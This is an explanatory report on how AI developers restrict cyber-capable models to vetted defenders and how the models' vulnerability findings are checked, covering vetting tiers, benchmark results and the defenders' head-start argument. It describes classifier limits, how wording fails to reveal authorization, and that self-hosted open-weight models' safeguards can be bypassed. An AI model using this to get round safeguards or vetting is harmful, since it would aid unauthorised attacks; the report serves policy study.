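# Restricted AI models for security work: who gets access and how their findings are checked

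## What these models can do, and why access and checking became questions

In security work, a restricted model is an AI model that only approved users may run, or a setting, reserved for those users, in which a model refuses fewer requests. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American AI developers, both offer such models. With little human help, their newest systems can search a program for security flaws and write working attacks on the flaws they find. A browser maker wants that ability to repair its own software, while a criminal wants to use it on other people's. The developers therefore have to decide who gets access, and approved users have to check whether the flaws the model reports are real.

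### One bug and the words for it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not permit, such as a missing check on the length of an input. Suppose a server sets aside 16 bytes of memory for each visitor's username, but the programmer forgot to check the username's length. If a visitor sends 200 characters, the first 16 fill the space and the other 184 overwrite whatever the program stores next to it.

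A researcher who suspects the flaw can set up a copy of the server, send it 200 copies of the letter A and watch it crash. That message is a proof of concept, a test that shows a vulnerability exists by triggering it, without necessarily doing harm. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain something the owner did not permit. The same message sent to a stranger's server is already a crude exploit, because it crashes the server. A better exploit takes more work. The memory near the username may hold the address of the instruction the program should run next. An attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes carefully can replace that address and make the server run code of the attacker's choosing.

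The fix might be a single line that rejects long names. But until the server's users install it, anyone who learns of the flaw can attack them. Security researchers therefore usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish only after a fix or an agreed delay.

In a similar real case, Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system, which let anyone crash a server by sending it a couple of pieces of data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) looked for the fix. He found an OpenBSD notice of 25 March about malformed network packets that could crash the system, and traced it to one line added to code that was indeed about 27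 years old. Computers on a network tell each other which data has arrived, and the new line makes OpenBSD ignore any such message that refers to data from before the oldest piece still unconfirmed. OpenBSD filed the change as a reliability fix. Nobody in Willison's account claims that the bug allowed more than a crash.

### Why a filter cannot sort defenders from attackers

To find the username bug, a person or a model has to work out where outside data enters the program, how far it travels and what lies beside it in memory. To prove the bug exists, they have to construct a message that triggers it. An attacker has to do all of this too, and also decide what to overwrite. Defenders need the same knowledge to repair the bug, since the natural way to test a patch is to run the attack again and check that it fails. Security people call such knowledge dual use because it is useful for both defence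 and attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the security skill of Mythos Preview to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, there is no separate attacking skill for a developer to remove.

The overlap has limits, as Anthropic's own tests show. Its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. When Anthropic had the model try to turn those vulnerabilities into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. So in early 2026 Anthropic had a model that was good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them, and nobody needed a rule to separate the two abilities. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, according to the passage that Willison quotes, the model produced 181 working exploits. In 29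 further cases it gained control of the processor's registers, which is usually a step towards a working exploit.

Developers use classifiers, separate automatic filters that read requests and answers and block those judged dangerous. A classifier relies on the words of the conversation, which often do not show whether the user intends harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could lead to a responsible repair or a break-in, and a user can write "my" about code that belongs to someone else.

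OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the same model responded differently to an identically worded request depending on whether OpenAI had vetted the user. The request was for a proof of concept, including the exploit, for a published vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, either the filter flagged the chat or the model declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted user, the model wrote a deliberately vulnerable server, an exploit for it and a set of instructions.

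OpenAI then showed a follow-up request to try the exploit on a live web address. The model for vetted users refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group, wrote the attack and reported a successful trial against a local test service. OpenAI chose these examples, so they are poor evidence of how often the boundaries hold. They do show the difficulty, because a tester with a signed contract and an intruder would both type that web address, and nothing in it reveals authorization, meaning the owner's permission to test the system.

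Some requests are plainly malicious from their wording alone, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse them, whoever asks. Requests to steal credentials are one example. Many other requests are ambiguous, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers also stops the people who fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in February, when it warned that safeguards it was still adjusting might affect developers and security professionals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that by April the company was arguing that risk depends on the user, the evidence for trusting that user and the level of access, as well as on the model.

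### The releases of 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Users who verified their identity would get fewer refusals, and security teams that needed more access could apply to an invitation-only programme.

On 7 April, Anthropic went further and withheld an entire model, Mythos Preview, from general release, although it was a general-purpose model suited to any sort of programming work. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a coalition of large technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic said it wanted to give ordinary users access to models of this class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

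A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of a model already on sale that it had trained for security work. OpenAI restricted only the variant, which refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said this model was barely more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and that the training had mainly made it refuse less often. A restricted model may therefore be more capable than the ordinary version or may only refuse less, and users can't tell which from its name.

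On 10 August OpenAI sorted its approved users into two access tiers, which determine the models and kinds of request each user is allowed. Daybreak Blue covers general defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds the specially trained cyber models. The new model in the Red tier was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more skilled and refuse fewer requests, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Blue closed a gap that had left responders at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, unable to use frontier models during an incident of their own. Anthropic introduced three tiers of its own on 6 October.

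OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the next model on 5 November. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework for grading dangerous capabilities. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* correctly contrasts this with the High rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber, but leaves out GPT-6 Astra, the model of which GPT-6 Cyber is a version. OpenAI had already named Astra in September as its first model to reach Critical. It sold Astra widely, with safeguards, and described it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, so a Critical rating does not by itself keep a model from the public. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, the version trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

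Both companies had newer models by early December. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber in a post of 2 December, which ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026) reproduced. The post promised eligible customers early access through OpenAI's own services and Amazon's, but said the model was still "coming soon" to Amazon's platform.

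### How good the models are, and who measured it

Most of the striking figures come from the companies that sell the models. Besides the Firefox experiment, Anthropic described an attack by Mythos Preview on FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave an outsider with no account full control of the machine. Operating systems commonly block code that arrives as data from running, which defeats the simple version of the username attack. Attackers usually get around this by stringing together fragments of code already in the machine's memory. Mythos Preview built a chain of 20 such fragments and split it over several network packets.

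The model could also combine flaws. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said that it made exploits out of three, four or sometimes five vulnerabilities that would each achieve little alone. This matters to defenders who set minor bugs aside, because a bug's seriousness then depends on what other flaws the system has.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities that the tester specifies, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to IBTimes Australia. This is a clear improvement in attacking known flaws, but the test doesn't measure how well the model finds flaws itself. OpenAI's researchers also used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities and to develop exploits for hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the 81 vulnerabilities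 as high severity, so that rating came from outside OpenAI. IBTimes Australia cautions that independent verification of the rest remains limited.

Outsiders have supplied some other evidence. Willison's search confirmed that OpenBSD had fixed a bug matching Anthropic's description, a small check that anyone can repeat. The testimony he collected from maintainers, the people responsible for open-source software, is probably stronger evidence. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel recalled that AI-written security reports used to be so obviously wrong that they were funny, but that about a month before he spoke, the reports became good and the flaws in them real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a tool for transferring data, described the same change and said he was spending hours a day on the reports. Neither man had anything to sell, and both were talking about reports they received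 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so most of those reports presumably came from models that anyone could use.

### Two questions that need separate answers

The number of reported vulnerabilities has kept growing. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or have been fixed. Booz Allen, an American contractor in the pilot, said that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Anthropic expects confirming flaws to become the bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it.

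Suppose a model reads the username server's code and reports the missing length check. Whether the user should have had access to the model depends on who they are and whether the server's owner agreed to the test. Those facts don't settle whether the report is true, which depends on the server itself. Another routine, several files away, might cut every name to 16 characters before it arrives, in which case the 200 As would do nothing and the report would be a false alarm.

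Vetting cannot catch that mistake, because an approved defender receives the same false alarm as anyone else. Testing does not protect against the wrong user, since a crash would prove the flaw to an attacker as well as to the owner. Until someone sends the 200 letters and watches what happens, the report is only a candidate finding, which is a flaw that a model has reported but nobody has confirmed.

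## The case for restricting access, premise by premise

The main argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders a head start. Selected defenders use the model first to find and fix flaws in important software, so fewer flaws remain by the time attackers have a comparable model. If the owner of the username server learns about the missing length check in April and every user installs the fix by August, an attacker who gets a good enough model in September gains nothing from that bug.

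The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The model gives attackers something they lack.
2. Defenders can turn early access into patches that people have installed.
3. The restriction holds long enough for that to happen.
4. The gain exceeds the harm to the defenders left out.

### Where the idea comes from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement that OpenAI was then using for GPT-3, an early language model. The model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests without holding a copy. The developer can set rules, monitor use and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Users can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards because they don't have the file. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

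He doubted that developers could achieve the same by publishing only part of a dual-use technology, since people would learn either too little to use it or enough to use it for anything. A developer can set finer limits on access to a running model, and can also revoke that access.

Shevlane wanted to prevent harmful use, but in security work, withholding a model also does harm because defenders need it. *Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), addresses this problem. It uses the term "differential access" for shaping who gets AI security capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote lower-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except a few selected defenders.

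In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon recall that their 2025 report proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three became partners in Project Glasswing eleven months after that report. The paper compares restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but is not a cure.

### What attackers lack

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, argued that attackers without the model lacked little. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight models he tried found the FreeBSD flaw. One of them costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

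The OpenBSD bug was harder because it depends on how computer arithmetic wraps round when numbers get very large. One small model worked out the whole attack and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made. Another, Qwen3 32B, had done well on FreeBSD but concluded that the OpenBSD code was robust.

However, Fort gave the models the one function that contained the flaw rather than asking them to search FreeBSD. He also told them that the function handled credentials arriving over the network and that a certain length value came from the incoming packet, so the sender could choose it. Fort acknowledges that his tests don't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. He argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search, so the choice of model matters less than people think. AISLE runs such a system, and in June it claimed that the capability had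 never been exclusive to Mythos.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested five models without the narrowing. It gave each model the entire file and asked it to find the vulnerability, eight times per bug. No model gave a completely correct answer. On the OpenBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 blamed the wrong function all eight times. When shown only the right function, it identified at least two of the bug's three components every time. This result also suits Semgrep, since the company concluded that models do best when conventional scanning first picks out the promising code.

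Semgrep and an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, object that Fort's prompts came close to describing the bug. Fort published the prompts, so readers can judge. A reader found an apparently more serious problem. He gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on the repaired code. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one was right on every run of both the vulnerable and the repaired code. A model that reports a flaw in any code it is given will also flag all the code that has one, so eight successes out of eight are weaker evidence of skill than they appear.

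The most favourable result for public models comes from a Vidoc Security test described in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Vidoc paired two then publicly available models with an open-source coding agent, a program that lets a model work through code in steps. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. The cost was under $30 per file. Opus had failed Semgrep's test on the same bug, so the tools around a model clearly matter, as Fort says. But anyone reproducing a known bug already knows there is something to find, which an attacker facing hundreds of thousands of files does not.

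The evidence that attackers lacked something is much stronger for writing exploits. In July 2026, two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The testers told the model about each vulnerability and counted how often it could use it to run code of its choosing. Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the most capable models, tested with their safeguards switched off, succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average.

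In the summer of 2026, an attacker who relied on downloadable models could get help with finding flaws but much less help with exploiting them. That is a stronger reason to restrict exploit writing than to restrict the search for flaws. Restricting access gives defenders a head start mostly over criminals, because, as Ee and Kraprayoon point out, a hostile state could develop a comparable model itself or train one on the answers of someone else's.

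### From early access to installed patches

By June, the roughly 50 initial partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed on the affected machines. In the same announcement, Anthropic described checking, disclosure and patching as the bottleneck.

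A model can report a flaw in minutes, but getting it fixed is slow. Somebody has to confirm the flaw and tell the maintainers, who write a fix and test whether it breaks anything. Then the administrators of every affected system have to test the fix again and find time to install it. They have good reason to be careful. Ee and Kraprayoon point to the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted airports around the world. They think AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, and they fear that developers will receive more valid reports than they can handle.

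Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw. Willison found the OpenBSD fix through a public notice and could read the changed line. An attacker can do the same and learn how to crash any OpenBSD machine that has not been updated. If defenders fix flaws quickly but users install the fixes slowly, those users may be worse off for a while than if nobody had looked for the flaws.

Anthropic replies that the models help with the later steps too. Many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. A flaw caught before release never reaches customers, so they have no patch to install. Ee and Kraprayoon add that access should go first to companies with many customers, such as cloud providers. A cloud provider that repairs software on its own servers protects all its customers at once.

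Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These organisations often run old systems that they cannot easily interrupt, and they struggle to hire security staff. They have survived partly because human attackers were scarce and had more attractive targets. Cheap automated attacks would remove that protection, and patches would not make up for it if they were left uninstalled. The premise is therefore plausible for software that its maker updates automatically, but doubtful for a control system in a water plant.

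### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was very short. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish, which only Mythos Preview had done before, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI dates both models to April 2026. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own servers, behind filters, so attackers gained less from it than defenders did. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which could be as early as December 2026. It warned that some of them could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

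Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict because anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer can't monitor what users do or ban them. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task when AISI tested it, and the testers asked again.

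AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from a set of 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest to an expert with ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on this second comparison because it has fewer such networks to test on.

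Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the lead seems to be shrinking. Attackers who wait for open models also pay less. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

AISI warns against adding four to seven months to April 2026 to predict that attackers will have something like Mythos Preview between August and November. The closed models in its comparison came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI had recorded. Open models may not repeat that jump on the same schedule.

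Later results are mixed. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release for download in late July, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The best closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. But Kimi K3 failed to write a single complete exploit for Chrome. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, suggests that open models now have enough security knowledge and mainly lack the reliability to complete long operations.

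By November the gap looked smaller. The testing company Vals ran models on two simulated corporate networks, and the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reported that an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for the best model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the low price gives defenders a strong reason to use open models, and the-geek.ru adds that restrictions on closed models may work less well than their developers hoped. Two tests by one company are limited evidence, and they concern moving through networks more than writing new exploits. But they are the best available sign that a restriction imposed in the spring was becoming less effective by the autumn.

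Events outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Some people called a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 "Black October". The wave led Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, to reconsider his views on the danger of open models. But he also guessed, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), that much of what was happening was defenders putting more people and money into patching. A successful head start for defenders would also produce a wave of disclosures, so we can't tell from the number of disclosures whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

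### An example with numbers

A hypothetical example shows how the length of the lead and slow patching interact. Suppose 1,000 systems all contain the same 100 flaws, and attackers will be able to find all 100 once they have a comparable model. Counting each flaw on each system, there are 100,000 openings.

Defenders get the model five months before attackers do, and it finds half of the flaws immediately. Checking the reports, disclosing them and preparing fixes takes two months, which leaves three months for installation. Half of the unpatched systems install the fixes every three months. By the time attackers get the model, defenders have closed 50 flaws on 500 systems, which is 25,000 openings, or 25% of the total.

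The share closed is the share of flaws found × (1 − ½^(months left for installation ÷ 3)), where 3 is the number of months it takes half of the unpatched systems to update. The table changes one number at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Change | Openings closed when attackers catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Checking and disclosure take one month instead of two | 30% |
| Half of systems update every six weeks instead of every three months | 38% |
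| The lead lasts ten months instead of five | 42% |
| The model finds all of the flaws instead of half | 50% |

The share of flaws found matters most here, because it limits how many defenders can fix. If their model misses half of the flaws, they can fix only the other half, however long their lead. Each extra month helps less as the slower systems get patched. But if checking and disclosure delay fixes by five months, defenders will have fixed nothing when attackers arrive.

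Organisations admitted late benefit less for the same reason. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, two months after the first group. In the example, a group that joins two months late has one month left for installation and closes about 10% of its openings.

Closing 25% of the openings could cut successful attacks by more or less than 25%. The reduction could be smaller because an attacker may need only one of the 75,000 openings that remain. But some attacks need several flaws at once, like the combinations that Mythos Preview put together. If developers repair half of a system's flaws at random, an attack that depends on three particular flaws has a one in eight chance of still working.

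### The defenders left out

Anthropic and OpenAI both expected attackers to get this capability eventually, but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. In June, Anthropic still planned to wait for reliable safeguards, which to its knowledge no developer had yet built. Until then, it would give access first to the organisations where an attack would do the most damage.

OpenAI had argued for wider access in April. In its action plan, it said advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay in a few hands. It also opposed limiting such systems to a small group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

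Yet the same post limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, and OpenAI has restricted its later cyber models too. So OpenAI does decide centrally, at least for its most permissive models. Its defence is that it decides by rule. It wants to use objective criteria and identity checks, increasingly automated, so that anyone who meets the criteria gets access. This differs from choosing partners by name because outsiders can find out what would qualify them. But OpenAI still writes the criteria, and strict criteria can exclude as many people as a list of names would.

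The two companies did differ in scale. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, most of whom would get ordinary models with fewer refusals. Anthropic's Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion. When Anthropic announced that expansion, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing had admitted about one in a thousand of them.

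Anthropic replies that its partners' work protects many people who never use the model. It estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, a hospital that uses the system benefits without access to the model. This argument holds for shared software but not for a booking program that the hospital commissioned for itself, because no Glasswing partner will ever look at that program.

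The hospital might not have used the model even if it had been given access. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that an organisation without spare security staff can put a new tool to work just because it has permission. If they are right, exclusion does little harm to the weakest organisations at first. It most harms people who have the skill to use the model but no large institution behind them, such as the independent researchers who have complained about being shut out. Excluding them also reduces the share of flaws that defenders find, which was the number that mattered most in the example.

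How much excluded defenders lose depends on how much better the restricted model is than public ones. If Fort is right that cheap models can do most of the work of discovery, excluded defenders can do that work too, and the restriction has little effect either way. If Mythos Preview can do things that no public model can, the restriction denies more to both attackers and excluded defenders. A critic therefore can't easily claim both that the model is nothing special and that withholding it is a grave injustice.

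The developers also have their own interests. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times cited unnamed sources who said Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If so, the head-start argument could still be right, but Anthropic might lift the restriction once it has the capacity, even if the danger remains.

Shevlane had anticipated the complaint that controlled access concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model doesn't distribute power in the way people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say over how anyone else uses it. A hospital with its own copy of Mythos Preview, for example, could not stop a criminal gang from using another. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy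 with Differential Access*, call the two companies' programmes important but limited in scope and want the American administration to lead a larger effort.

Restricting access to a model also disadvantages everyone outside the programme, as Ee and Kraprayoon mention, because few people can check what the developer claims about it. Fort and Semgrep had no access to Mythos Preview when they tried to work out how far ahead of other models it was, so they could only test other models on the handful of bugs that Anthropic had chosen to publish.

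## Who qualifies as a defender

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was putting less effort into restricting what its models could do and more into verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. But developers can't observe an applicant's intentions, so they have to ask for evidence they can check or, failing that, signed assurances.

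### Four things an applicant can show

Suppose someone wants access to a restricted model to test the username server. The developer might ask who they are, whether they are good at security work, whether the server's owner has agreed to the test, and how much depends on the server. These are separate questions, though it's easy to lump them together under the word "trusted". Confirming someone's identity, for example, doesn't show that the owner has agreed to the test.

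Proof of identity ties the account to a real person or company. The developer can then ban the account's owner, the police can find them, and a banned user would find it harder to return under an invented name. Proof of identity doesn't show what the applicant intends, and it fails if the documents are borrowed or stolen.

A professional certificate or a list of past discoveries shows that an applicant can do the work. Developers have reason to care about this, because a user who can't recognise a false alarm will pass it on to a maintainer. But competence doesn't show that the applicant is honest, and a skilled attacker does more damage than a clumsy one. A record of reporting flaws is better evidence of honesty than an exam, because the applicant told maintainers about flaws that criminals would have wanted, though they could still sell the next one they find.

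Authorization is the most direct evidence of whether a test is an intrusion. A letter from a server's owner shows that the owner permits a particular test on that server. But the model's developer approves an applicant once, and the applicant then spends months testing systems that hadn't been chosen at the time of the application. Applicants can promise to get permission for every test, but they can't prove in advance that they will.

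The importance of the system an applicant protects is a reason to admit some applicants before others. More people benefit from a power company's repairs than from a hobbyist's. But the company's importance doesn't show that its staff are competent, and a criminal who took over its account might do more harm than one who took over the hobbyist's.

### What Anthropic asks for

The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, set different requirements for each of its three tiers.

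Defense Access, the lowest tier, is open to organisations and individuals. An individual needs a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. All applicants must describe their security work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reported that individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's checklist doesn't require proof of such a record, but a link to one can speed up the review. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, so the review is probably an identity check and a brief assessment of the applicant's stated purpose.

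Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission. Penetration testers try to break into a system at its owner's request, and a red team does the same while imitating a real attacker. Anthropic asks for different evidence from different kinds of team:

| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and either certified testers, public work or a redacted test report |
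| Testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: a recent CVE credit, the right to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, or a testing accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months |
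| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue, and a CVE credit names whoever found it. FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to security incidents. CREST accredits testing firms and certifies individual testers. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

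Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant. A link to a public registry counts for more than a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile, and the name on the evidence has to match the applicant's. Such evidence works well for establishing identity and competence, though the requirement of one recent CVE credit can be easy to meet, since the list sets no minimum severity for the flaw.

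The application process works much less well for checking authorization. In-house and government teams have to confirm that someone approves each test, but this is only the applicant's own statement. The list for testing firms doesn't include such a confirmation, even though their business is testing other people's systems. These firms do need separate approval before they use the model for clients, and Help Net Security notes that participants may test only systems they are authorized to assess. At the time of application, however, Anthropic has little proof that anyone will follow this rule.

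Eligibility for Specialized Access, the highest tier, depends most on how important the target is. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or the infrastructure that banks use to pay each other, and must list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. It says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid isn't enough to qualify for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without a new approval for the models they already used.

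Anthropic also requires applicants to take security measures, because vetting does not stop a thief from taking over an honest user's account. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that its staff need more than a password to log in and that it replaces its programs' access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over their login. For Red Team Access, the organisation must run background checks on its testers and control the devices they use.

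### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's published criteria are much less specific. Under the rules in force in November 2026, it considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It may ask an organisation about its security capabilities and the work it wants to do. Users may test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

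OpenAI's criteria cover roughly the same ground as Anthropic's, but they don't specify whether one CVE credit is enough for a testing firm to qualify. Vague criteria are harder for an attacker to game, but they also give an honest applicant less idea of what to prepare, which weakens OpenAI's case that it admits people by objective rules rather than at its own discretion.

OpenAI has more precise requirements for individuals. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that the account's owner is present. Existing users had until 1 October to meet the account requirements. Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval, and approval gives access only to Daybreak Blue.

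By November, only businesses could apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI acknowledged that some individuals had access as an exception. In August, it had described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. A business with Red access needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering the model to selected Red customers at first and planned to extend it to all of them.

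### Five hard cases

An independent researcher with no employer can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue by proving her identity, but both companies bar her from applying for the next tier, even if she has found and reported 20 serious vulnerabilities. A testing firm can meet Anthropic's evidence requirement for Red Team Access with a single CVE credit, while her 20 credits don't count because they are in her name rather than a firm's. She might register a company, earn a new credit in its name and apply again, but the extra paperwork wouldn't make her more skilled.

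There is a reasonable argument for treating security testers who work alone differently from those employed by a company. A company can run background checks, and it has contracts and a reputation to lose. A colleague may also notice when a tester misuses the model. But a criminal can register a company too, so requiring testers to work for one probably works better against impulsive misuse than against a patient attacker.

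If two experienced testers leave a large firm to start their own, after six months they might have certificates and satisfied clients, but no accreditation and no CVE credit in the new firm's name. They would fail Anthropic's test for smaller firms because the business is less than a year old. A founder working alone would fail even after a year, because Anthropic requires two certified testers. The new firm could still get a lower tier, because an applicant for Red Team Access who qualifies for one receives it while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. It would need further approval to use the model for clients.

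Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the easiest claim to authorization, because anyone can see from a project's public history that they are responsible for the code. Anthropic lists maintainers among those who can apply for Defense Access as individuals. They need a paid plan, and those who work under a pseudonym must give the company their real name. Neither company requires individuals to show that their software is important, which helps maintainers who don't know that thousands of other programs use their small library.

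An open-source maintainer may also get help without applying. In June OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, an initiative to help open-source projects fix reported flaws. More than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including curl, Go and Python. Projects outside the scheme still depend on their maintainers having time to use the model.

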